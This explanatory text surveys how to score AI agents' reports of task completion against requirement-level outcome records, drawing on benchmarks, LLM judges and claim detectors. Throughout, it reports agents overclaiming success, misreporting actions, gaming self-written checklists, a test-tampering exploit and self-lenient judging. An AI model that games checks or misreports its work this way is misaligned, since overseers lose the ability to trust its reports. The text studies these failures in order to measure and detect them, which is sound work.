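The same work can look partly done or almost entirely undone, depending on the size of the items scored. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FilingLoop*, using 380 tasks based on past reviews by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly of companies preparing to sell shares to the public. One agent plays the SEC reviewer and looks for gaps in a company's filing, and another plays the company's lawyer and revises the filing. The researchers split the 3,012 original SEC comments they scored into 6,099 separate requirements, so that a good explanation to the SEC earns no credit for an amendment the agent never made. The table gives the share of each kind of item that four of their eight configurations completed.

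| Configuration | Requirements | Comments | Tasks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilingLoop, learning between tasks | 27.96% | 20.75% | 5.00% | 2.08% |
| FilingLoop, fixed instructions | 24.28% | 16.90% | 3.95% | 1.04% |
| mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.74% | 16.37% | 5.26% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.13% | 14.84% | 4.74% | 0% |

A comment counts as complete only if all its requirements are met, and the same rule applies to tasks and companies. The best configuration therefore met 1,705 requirements but finished only 19 tasks. The ranking of configurations also depends on which level is counted. FilingLoop with fixed instructions beats Codex on requirements and comments but completes fewer tasks, 15 to 18. Differences that small mean little, particularly because the researchers did not measure how often their grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with people.

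Scoring reports only on whole tasks discards most of the information. The best configuration had 361 failures and 19 successes at that level, so an agent could be right 95% of the time by always reporting "not done". If reports were scored on each requirement, the agent would have to say which 28% of the requirements it had met.

A reasonable rule is to split a requirement when one part can fail without the other and the developer would do something different in each case. In the export task, R9 covers descriptions with a comma and descriptions with a line break. The agent handled only the commas, so neither "met" nor "not met" describes its work well. Splitting R9 in two lets the agent report accurately on each part and raises task credit from 7 of 10 to 8 of 11 (73%). Splitting R1 into "there is a button" and "its label is Export" would add an item without telling the developer anything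 useful.

Weights are another way to stop small items from dominating. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, wrote 2,159 items for 300 tasks, or 7.2 per task, covering office workflows, images and video, and professional consultations. Some items are fixed checks of file contents or tool settings, and a judge handles open-ended ones such as the quality of a text. The score for a run is

safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1.

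Completion is the weighted share of items met, with weights chosen for each task. Robustness is the share of tool types the agent got working again after the researchers made them fail. A single match with any of 125 rules on forbidden actions sets safety to zero and cancels the rest of the score.

In the export task, a developer who cares most about large exports might give R8 a weight of 3 and everything else 1. Task credit would fall from 70% to 7/12, or 58%. Someone else might treat the login check (R7) as a gate. Both are sensible ways to value the work, but neither changes which requirements the agent met. Storing the verdicts unweighted and applying weights afterwards is safer, because otherwise a failed gate would make an agent's accurate statements about the other nine requirements look false.

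### Requirements that are hard to settle

Some requirements depend on others, as R3 to R6 depend on the download in R2. If the download comes out empty, a carelessly written script might still pass R4, since an empty file has no badly formatted dates. Each check should therefore fail when the thing it examines is missing. The record should probably note that the four resulting failures come from one fault. FilingLoop has the same pattern. If every requirement had an independent 28% chance of success, at most about 15% of comments would be complete, since 62.7% contain more than one requirement. The actual figure was 20.75%, because failures clustered. When the reviewing agent never raised a concern, all the requirements under it failed together, and this accounts for 87.6% of the unmet requirements.

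An agent can also meet a requirement and then break it. Suppose it gets the totals right (R5), runs a passing test, and later rounds the amounts to speed up the export. The log still contains the passing test, but the developer gets a file that doesn't add up. This is the main reason for running all the checks at the end. The agent's work can also damage something outside the list, as when the new export code breaks the existing login page. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues check for this separately by comparing every change to a filing with the permitted evidence and flagging changes that add unsupported claims or damage passages that were already sound. They report this harm alongside the accuracy figures without subtracting it. For software, a simpler check is to add an item requiring that all tests that passed before the work still pass.

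Implicit requirements create a conflict with the quotation rule. A developer may never write that strangers must not download other people's expenses (R7), yet would be alarmed if they could. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, who built a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, give the example of a refund. The customer asks only for the money, but company policy also requires the agent to confirm before paying and to report afterwards. Their system can search a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. It turns the ones that apply into checks and records each rule's identifier, so an implicit item still has a source that people can look up. Without the library, agreement with the official verdicts on tau2-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.472. (The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce.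 The researchers counted a missing verdict as a wrong one.)

Finally, the available evidence cannot settle some requirements. For example, the tester may have no way to create 50,000 expenses. In Veritas, if none of the evidence could show whether a requirement holds, the verifier declares it unchecked and doesn't invent a substitute test. Sun and colleagues also separate checks that are impossible in the captured environment from checks that crashed, which is useful because a crashed check may work on a second attempt. An outcome record therefore needs a third value, "undetermined", beside met and not met.

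The export record has seven requirements met, two not met and one, R8, undetermined. Task credit is 7 of 9 (78%) without R8 and between 70% and 80% with it. Any claim about R8 should count neither for nor against the agent's report.

Qin and colleagues leave undetermined items out of the score. Counting them as failures widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, which looks like an improvement, but they rejected the change because it treats missing evidence as evidence of failure. Since a score based on three settled items out of ten is much weaker than one based on nine, they publish the share of items that the evidence settled next to each score.

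### Lists written by the agent

Letting the agent write the list would save effort, since it has to plan the work anyway, but it would also let the agent improve its score without doing more work or saying anything false. In the export task, "all done" is right about 7 of 10 requirements. If the agent adds ten trivial items that it has certainly met, such as "the page still loads" and "the button has a label", the same report is right about 17 of 20, or 85%. Task credit rises by the same amount. If the agent leaves out R8, R9 and R10 instead, the report is right about 7 of 7.

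An agent may leave a requirement out of its report without meaning to. If it forgot about a required user guide while working, it will probably also forget it when listing what the task required. A tool that checks the claims an agent makes, such as Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, cannot find a requirement that no claim mentions.

Sun and colleagues prevent this by showing the model that writes the acceptance conditions only the task and basic facts about the starting files. It does not see the agent's account, log or finished work, so the agent cannot shrink the goal to something like passing the tests it was given. An agent may still keep its own list for planning, but the scorer has to compare the report with the frozen list, where the missing guide page is still R10.

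### Tests and comparisons of state

Errors in a check cause errors in the report score. A check that is too strict makes an accurate claim look like an overclaim, and one that is too lenient misses a real overclaim.

Tests give the same answer every time, but people often write them badly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe a screening in which 93 developers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. A later audit of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that passed this screening, found 26 whose tests accepted wrong fixes. Tests may be worthless if an agent can tamper with them. One exploit scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

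Tests written by language models tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. With the same underlying model, Veritas still had the highest agreement with the official verdicts of the eight systems compared, at 0.465. That is too low to use such verifiers without human review, at least on tasks of this kind.

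State comparison checks what changed in the system between the start and end of the work. It suits requirements about records, such as whether a refund exists. When both the comparison and the agent's log bear on a requirement, Zhang, Bai and colleagues let the comparison override the log, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. On one task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database had no record of an identity check. The Veritas verifier checked the database and rejected the run.

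Ye and colleagues show that a fixed rule can also beat a model that has the same information. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of their grader. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader's fixed rules caught, sometimes explaining away the agent's behaviour. When they added the server logs, the model missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The fixed rules did better because they ran as code, so any requirement that can be written as code should have a coded check.

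### Judges that read the transcript

Judges are still necessary for requirements such as "the guide explains exporting clearly". Many teams also use them to decide from the transcript whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested this use on about 300 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, divided roughly equally between false successes, true successes and honest failures. Five models served as judges, each with five prompts: read the whole conversation, read it without the closing message, verify five completion criteria first, see only the user's requests and the tool outputs, or go through the conversation turn by turn. Three of the judges also received a sixth prompt with the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never had.

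The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Five criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
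| Tool outputs only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not run | not run |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and many were close to chance. Giving the judges the specification did not fix this, so a lack of information about what the customer needed was not the main problem. Advani suggests that judges take confident language as evidence of success. Among failed runs, the AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures was only 0.18 to 0.30, which means the judges usually rated runs that admitted failure as worse than runs that hid it. The best result in the table came from removing the closing message, which fits Advani's explanation.

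Advani also tried three judges on AppWorld, where they saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.537. This number is hard to interpret, though Advani presents it as another failure. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, and it was incomplete in both groups being compared, the false successes and the honest failures. A perfect judge would therefore answer "no" every time and score 0.5. Scores well below that are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 at first and 0.274 with a checklist, so it usually rated the false successes as more likely to be complete than the honest failures.

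A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company reviewed the 10% of conversations rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. However, half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.69 or lower when it moved between airline and retail conversations. It also gives only one number per conversation, so it can help a person choose what to inspect but cannot fill in an outcome record.

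### Verdicts that must cite evidence

Advani's judges had to form an opinion from a transcript. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a judge called Sauron that has to show where each verdict comes from. In one example, an agent updates a savings report and replies only that it has done so. One requirement of the task is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data.

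An investigating model searches the saved files and the log with small queries and finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. It submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of its source, which a separate component retrieves. If the claim is an exact value, code compares it with the source. If it needs interpretation, another model sees only the claim and the cited passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim. Claims that fail go back to the investigator with a reason. The investigator then proposes "unmet", and a further component accepts that verdict only if the verified claims support it. The record lists the evidence behind each verdict so that a person can check it later.

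The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs, for which people had judged 2,586 requirements and found about 30% unmet. They scored how well it found the unmet requirements using F1, which combines the share of flagged requirements that are unmet with the share of unmet requirements that are flagged. Flagging every requirement would score about 0.46. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96. A rival judge that inspects the final state but not the log scored 0.92, and one that read only the agent's response scored 0.65.

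They also planted faults in other runs, including false claims of success, and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. The response-only judge caught 51% and wrongly flagged 68%. Given the full log, it caught 84% and wrongly flagged 13%, but did very badly where the agent's claims conflicted with the final state.

Most of the benefit seems to come from having the evidence rather than from the citation rule. In a smaller test, removing access to the log lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, while removing the verification of claims lowered it by 0.03. The log matters because some requirements concern the process, such as consulting an account before reporting its balance, and may leave no trace in the final state. Sauron also has no "undetermined" value, so it marks any requirement still undecided when its budget runs out as unmet.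 This is cautious for grading work but would make some accurate reports look like overclaims.

Advani's judges are old by now, and newer models have mainly helped judges that can inspect the work. Sanayei and colleagues tried eight newer models, and the response-only judge never exceeded 0.70 with any of them. Sun and colleagues similarly found that when GPT-5.6 Luna scored transcripts of Terminal-Bench runs, 139 of 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so it barely distinguished good runs from bad. It picked a successful run in 24 of 36 groups that mixed successes and failures. When the same model could run checks in a reconstruction of the final environment, it did so in 30. Neither group repeated Advani's tau2-bench experiment, and the measures differ, so it is uncertain how much judges have improved on that test.

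Sauron disagreed with the human labels in 65 of the 2,586 cases, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed. In 34 of them, Sauron marked a requirement unmet because of its literal wording or one subclause, while the annotators thought the agent had satisfied it overall. Splitting such requirements before the run would probably have prevented some of these disagreements.

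## What the agent is asked to report

If an agent reports in one word, a scorer has only one claim to compare with the ten verdicts in the export task's outcome record. The task setter can choose how much detail to ask for, from a yes-or-no flag to a checklist with evidence for every item.

### The export task in six formats

Suppose the agent has stopped work and reports sincerely. It knows it never wrote the guide page (R10). It believes everything else works, although it never tested a large export (R8) or a description with a line break (R9).

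With a single flag, the agent reports "done: no", which is true but doesn't identify what is missing. If it had forgotten about the guide, it would have reported "done: yes", as it would after flawless work.

When asked what fraction of the task is complete, the agent reports 90% because it counts nine of the ten requirements as met. The true figure is 70%. Even a correct answer of 70% would not show which requirements were met, since there are 120 ways to choose seven from ten. An agent could also report 70% while being wrong about two requirements, if it thought the login check had failed when it had passed and that line breaks worked when they didn't. The request also has to define the fraction, because "90% complete" could refer to requirements, effort or the agent's confidence.

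The other four formats ask about each requirement separately. The table shows what the same agent might write in each.

| | Met or unmet | With "not checked" | Probability | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 button | met | met | 0.99 | met: button visible in a screenshot of the page |
| R2 download | met | met | 0.98 | met: pressed the button and received a file |
| R3 columns | met | met | 0.98 | met: first line of the file has the four headings |
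| R4 dates | met | met | 0.97 | met: script checked the dates in 12 rows |
| R5 total | met | met | 0.95 | met: 12 amounts add up to the total on the page |
| R6 month filter | met | met | 0.93 | met: filtered to March and got only March rows |
| R7 login | met | met | 0.95 | met: request without a login was refused |
| R8 large export | met | not checked | 0.60 | not checked: largest test had 12 expenses |
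| R9 descriptions | met | met | 0.85 | met: "Lunch, taxi" stayed in one cell |
| R10 guide | not met | not met | 0.01 | not met: no change to the guide |

The plain checklist gives the correct status for eight requirements and the wrong status for R8 and R9. Its main advantage over prose is that the agent cannot leave out the guide page, because the list has a line for it. But with only two statuses, the agent has to guess about R8, and readers cannot tell that guess from a tested result.

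A "not checked" status lets the agent report without guessing and shows the developer where to test. It needs a precise definition, such as "the agent did the work but saw nothing that would settle whether the requirement holds". Otherwise an agent that never started the guide page could mark it "not checked" and hide that it hadn't done the work. The status describes the agent's evidence, so it can be accurate even when the tester finds that the requirement is unmet, as with R8. By contrast, the grader's "partially satisfied" verdict in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, describes the quality of the work.

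The new status doesn't help with R9, because the agent thinks its comma test settled the matter. It is also easy to overuse, since an agent can mark all ten lines "not checked" without saying anything false. The scoring rule has to deal with that. One crude way is to treat "not checked" as unmet, much as *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, gives no credit for criteria that its judge did not assess. In a report, though, this would turn the agent's accurate statement about R8 into a claim that large exports don't work.

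Probabilities let the agent express degrees of doubt. Their sum is also useful because it gives the number of requirements the agent expects to have met. The ten values in the table add up to 8.2, but the agent has met seven. However, the developer can't tell from a probability why the agent is unsure. A 0.60 might mean that the agent ran no test, or that it ran one that sometimes fails.

The checklist with evidence contains the same error about R9 as the others, but here the developer can catch it, because reading that the test used "Lunch, taxi" may make them wonder about line breaks. Yang and colleagues similarly propose that prose reports give, for each claim of completion, the version of the work, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. For the agent that wrongly reported "All clean", they suggest printing the code checker's output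 beside the claim. They have not tested whether such reports change what readers decide.

The agent also writes the evidence column, so it can describe a test it never ran or cite one that it ran on an earlier version of the work. A reference to a particular command in the log is safer than a description, because a script can look up the command.

### Fields that never change

A field in a report carries no information about the outcome if the agent fills it in the same way whether or not the work succeeded. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

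P(met | "success") = P(met) × P("success" | met) / P("success").

If the agent writes "success" equally often in both cases, the fraction on the right equals 1, and the report does not change the reader's probability.

The two AppWorld agent designs that Advani excluded, react and plan_exec, never wrote "fail". React wrote "success" in 1,503 runs and nothing in 837, while plan_exec wrote "success" in 1,099 and nothing in 1,241. Advani interprets the missing entries as runs that stopped in the middle of the task. For these designs, a missing entry is therefore probably more informative than a written one.

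In the two designs where agents sometimes reported failure, all 454 "fail" entries came from runs that had failed, so a reader could trust them. The "success" entries were much weaker evidence. Among runs with an entry, all of the successful ones and 75.8% of the failed ones had "success", so that entry multiplied the odds of success by only 1/0.758, or about 1.3. This would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of success from 50% to 57%.

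The same kind of field can be highly informative elsewhere. In Arnal and colleagues' Lean benchmark, Opus 5 solved 211 of 341 theorems and correctly flagged every theorem as solved or unsolved. Without the flags, a reader who knew only the overall solve rate would give each theorem a 62% chance of having been solved.

A checklist can fail in the same way as react's status field. If an agent ticks all ten boxes on every task, the report looks detailed but is no more informative than one that always says "done". The format's designer can test for this by comparing how often each status appears for requirements that were met and for requirements that were not. Some fields will be uninformative for one agent and useful for another.

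### Asking before, during and after the work

Reported probabilities can fail on calibration or discrimination. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items rated 0.8 turn out to be met. They discriminate well if met items receive higher values than unmet ones, which AUROC measures. An agent that gave every requirement in the export task 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, but its report would not help a reader find the three unmet requirements.

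In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for three models. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that average 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. The second agent could read files but not run or modify code, so it could not see test results.

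The researchers asked the second agent for its estimate before, during and after the first agent's work. Before the work, it had only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it could also read the first agent's log. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In a variant of this review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
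|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overestimate after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

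Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate of its chance of success was 99% before the work and 77% after it. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3. Such errors would lead to far more overclaims than underclaims in a report.

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents separate successes from failures. The AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after an ordinary review in all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one browser dark-mode task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that anyone could guess the exact name of a setting. After reading the change, it estimated 82%,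 but the change failed.

Estimates fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which was below its true success rate. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so a developer who stopped every run with falling confidence would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

Of the prompts in the table, the one telling the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration. In one task, an agent had added a new field to the list of data that a library website fetches, and the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that the code for displaying results would drop the field, and estimated 25%.

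Better calibration can come from finding more faults or from being more pessimistic. For GPT, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates about equally on successful attempts (0.11) and failed ones (0.12), so it only made the model more pessimistic. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with a fitted curve gave better calibration than the prompt did. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude). This suggests that the search found real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

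In these results, a reviewer with no memory of doing the work gave one number for the whole task. An agent that reports on its own work knows which tests it ran, which may make it better informed or more attached to its conclusions. The study also did not cover individual requirements. Looking for bugs may be more effective there, because asking "what description would break R9?" leads to line breaks more directly than asking "is this feature correct?", but this is a guess.

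### Models that judge their own answers item by item

More evidence on item-by-item judgement comes from single answers than from agents' work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge their own and one another's answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas", taken from the 541 prompts in IFEval. The others were 5,685 unit tests for 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the models had to predict whether the code would pass each test.

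For each model, the researchers took the items that its own answers failed and calculated the share it wrongly marked as satisfied. They divided this by the same share for answers from unrelated models. A model that wrongly passed 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model is equally lenient toward its own answers and those of unrelated models.

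On the programming problems, most models judged their own code more leniently. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all items correctly, but its few errors disproportionately involved its own code. Two models had ratios slightly below 1. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios exceeded 1, but only two did so by a statistically significant margin.

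Pombal and colleagues call this self-preference. Shared misunderstanding could produce the same numbers, because a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when judging the code. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, which doesn't suggest simple favouritism either. This matters for a completion report because, whatever the cause, a model's own verdict can be least reliable on the items where its work failed.

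Judging one item at a time produced slightly more self-leniency than judging the whole list at once. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. This result is only weak support for asking for the whole checklist at once, since they ran the comparison only on IFEval and left out the GPT-5 and Claude models. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the leniency but did not eliminate it.

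Some kinds of item may also be harder to self-assess than others. In *RubricOpt* (2026), a model scored its own answers on several qualities, and a different model rescored 1,200 of them. Where the second model had a clear preference, the two agreed 74.1% of the time on average, with 80.0% agreement on following instructions and 61.6% on verification and calibration. Agreement between two models doesn't establish accuracy, so this is only weak evidence that a model's report of whether it followed instructions is more reliable than its report of how well it checked its work.

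### Turning prose into claims

When nobody asks for a checklist, the agent usually reports in prose, and a scorer has to extract the claims. Suppose the agent closes the export task with "The Export button now downloads the filtered expenses as a CSV file, awkward descriptions are handled and all tests pass." The scorer splits this into separate claims, matches each one to a requirement and compares it with the outcome record. Here the agent claims that R1, R2, R6 and R9 are met. "All tests pass" can't be matched to a requirement without knowing what the tests cover. The scorer should record the other six requirements as "no claim", separate from "met" and "unmet".

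Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because the sentence can be partly true. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had only made preparations. Scoring the sentence as a single false claim would give no credit for the places the agent did update.

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector automates much of this process. It uses GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the log of the work up to that point, but not the user's later objections. It identifies the checkable claims and compares each one with the log, guided by the four categories of error the researchers had found in real sessions. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

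The researchers compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report, with permission to search the log. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so that the more numerous faithful claims did not dominate the score.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
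| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |

In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the error, but the plain prompt missed it. In another report, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted this claim because the log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. False alarms like this could teach agents to run pointless checks or to stop making sound inferences.

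The same researchers made the annotations and the detector, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors. The comparison does not show whether the categories caused the improvement, because the plain prompt also lacked a fixed output format. Even a perfect detector would compare claims with the log, not with an independently compiled record of outcomes.

A weaker model did much worse at a similar job. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether actions in the log supported the claims in agents' reports. They judged 99 of the claims by hand and found support for 36%, while the model had found support for 67%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185. One claim they rejected was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the test files but never run them. They published the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported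 claims but drew no conclusions from it.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mainly asked how the report relates to the agent's plan and actions. They analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, which Yang and colleagues also used. Each session has a log of actions, and many also have a stated plan and a final report. They reduced all three to sequences made up of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

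On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. When a model tried to reconstruct the log's mix of actions from the report alone, its average F1 was 0.202. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so the low coverage doesn't mean that agents hide 90% of what matters. A report that listed every file the agent opened would be of little use. But only 32% of the claims concerned outcomes, which are the claims a scorer can match directly to requirements.

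To compare the sequences, the researchers used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. With P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report, they defined

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|,

where |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Divergence is higher when the agent departs from its plan. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

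Suppose the agent planned to read the expenses page, write the export code, run the tests and write the guide page. It actually read the page, wrote the code, rewrote part of it and ran the tests. The plan is read, write, run, write, and the log is read, write, write, run. They share three steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If the agent reports that it wrote the code, ran the tests and wrote the guide, all three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. The step that matches only the plan is the false claim about R10, the guide page.

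Repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions, with a median of zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the two measures were positively correlated (0.548), and the researchers conclude that reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

Part of that correlation is built into the formulas. If divergence is zero, every planned step appears in the log in order, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and repair cannot be positive. Controlling for sequence length, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this constraint. A fairer test would compare the real reports with random ones of the same length. The drift is still plausible, and a scorer can check for it directly by looking for reported steps that are in the plan but not in the log.

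### Checklists that one session leaves for the next

On long projects, an agent may work through many sessions, each starting with an empty context window, so it depends on what it wrote down in the previous session. A summary of Anthropic's November 2025 engineering post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes a method that uses a persistent checklist. In the first session, the agent turns the request into a file of features, often more than 200, each with a description, steps for testing it and a field called "passes" that starts as false. In later sessions, it reads the file, works on a feature, tests it and changes the field to true. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* gives the example of building a copy of Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, where the agent listed over 200 features in the first session.

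Because every field starts at false, a requirement that the agent forgets stays marked as unfinished until somebody changes it, whereas in a closing message it tends to look finished. According to another summary, *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the instructions allow later sessions to edit only the "passes" field, which rules out dropping a difficult feature or rewording it into an easier one. The file uses JSON, a structured data format, partly because agents were less likely to make stray edits to it than to ordinary formatted text.

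The list is still the agent's report, not a record of outcomes. According to the November post's summary, agents often marked features as complete after testing small pieces of code, without checking that the features worked for a user. In the export task, a session might change R9 to true after its comma test, and later sessions would then have no reason to return to it. A false value could also mean that the agent hasn't started the work, hasn't tested it, or has tested it and found that it failed. A third status would help here as well. Yang and colleagues recommend that such files store established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately.

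In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic separated the agent that does the work from the one that marks it. An Anthropic engineer had found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed on testable criteria. One stage of building a video-game editor had 27. The second agent then used the running application as a user would and failed the stage if any score fell below a threshold.

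The second agent tested poorly at first. It would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. The engineer revised its instructions several times and reported that it was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the working agent critical of itself. This is one engineer's experience, without measured error rates. The working agent also drafts the criteria that are agreed on beforehand, so the arrangement depends on the evaluator noticing anything the draft leaves out.

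## Scoring a report against the outcome record

A report score compares what an agent stated about each requirement with the outcome record. For the export task, that record is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Several formulas can do this, and they rank the same reports differently. Some also give the agent a reason to report something other than what it believes.

### Scores for a checklist

Let yᵢ be 1 if requirement i is met and 0 if it is not. Let hᵢ be 1 if the agent ticks the requirement as met and 0 if the agent marks it unmet. For a task with n requirements, the usual measures are:

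- Per-item accuracy: the number of requirements with hᵢ = yᵢ, divided by n.
- Exact match: 1 if hᵢ = yᵢ for every requirement, and 0 otherwise.
- Precision on unmet items: of the requirements the agent marked unmet, the share that really are unmet.
- Recall on unmet items: of the requirements that really are unmet, the share the agent marked unmet.
- Error in the total: Σhᵢ − Σyᵢ, the number claimed minus the number met.

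F1 combines precision and recall. Here it is twice the number of unmet parts the agent correctly marked unmet, divided by the sum of the number it marked unmet and the number actually unmet.

Researchers use the same measures in multi-label classification, where a program attaches several yes-or-no labels to one thing. They call per-item accuracy the "Hamming score" and exact match "subset accuracy" (*From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer*, 2022).

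The table scores five reports on the export task. The last is the sincere checklist from the previous section, in which the agent admitted the missing guide page but believed everything else worked.

| Report | Accuracy | Exact match | Precision on unmet | Recall on unmet | F1 on unmet | Error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All met | 7/10 | 0 | undefined | 0/3 | 0 | +3 |
| Correct list | 10/10 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 | 0 |
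| Only R1–R4 and R8–R10 met | 4/10 | 0 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 | 0 |
| All unmet | 3/10 | 0 | 3/10 | 3/3 | 0.46 | −7 |
| Only R10 unmet | 8/10 | 0 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | +2 |

If an agent meets seven of ten requirements and reports all ten as met, seven of the reported statuses are correct, but the report identifies none of the three gaps. The accuracy of an "all met" report equals the share of requirements met, so for an agent that always reports this way, the report score adds no information beyond task credit.

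The report with R1 to R4 and R8 to R10 ticked has the right total because its three overclaims and three underclaims cancel out, but only four of its statuses are correct. Scoring only the total would give it the same perfect mark as the correct list, even though a developer relying on it would try to fix the three features that work and skip the three that don't.

"All unmet" has perfect recall because it flags every requirement. It has a higher F1 than "all met" but lower accuracy. F1 also depends on which status the scorer treats as positive. If that status is "met", "all met" gets 0.82 and "all unmet" gets 0.

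All of these measures can be calculated from the number of requirements n, the number met, the overclaims o and the underclaims u. For example, accuracy is 1 − (o + u)/n, and the error in the total is o − u. Publishing both error counts is safer than publishing any single summary, because readers can work out whichever measure they need.

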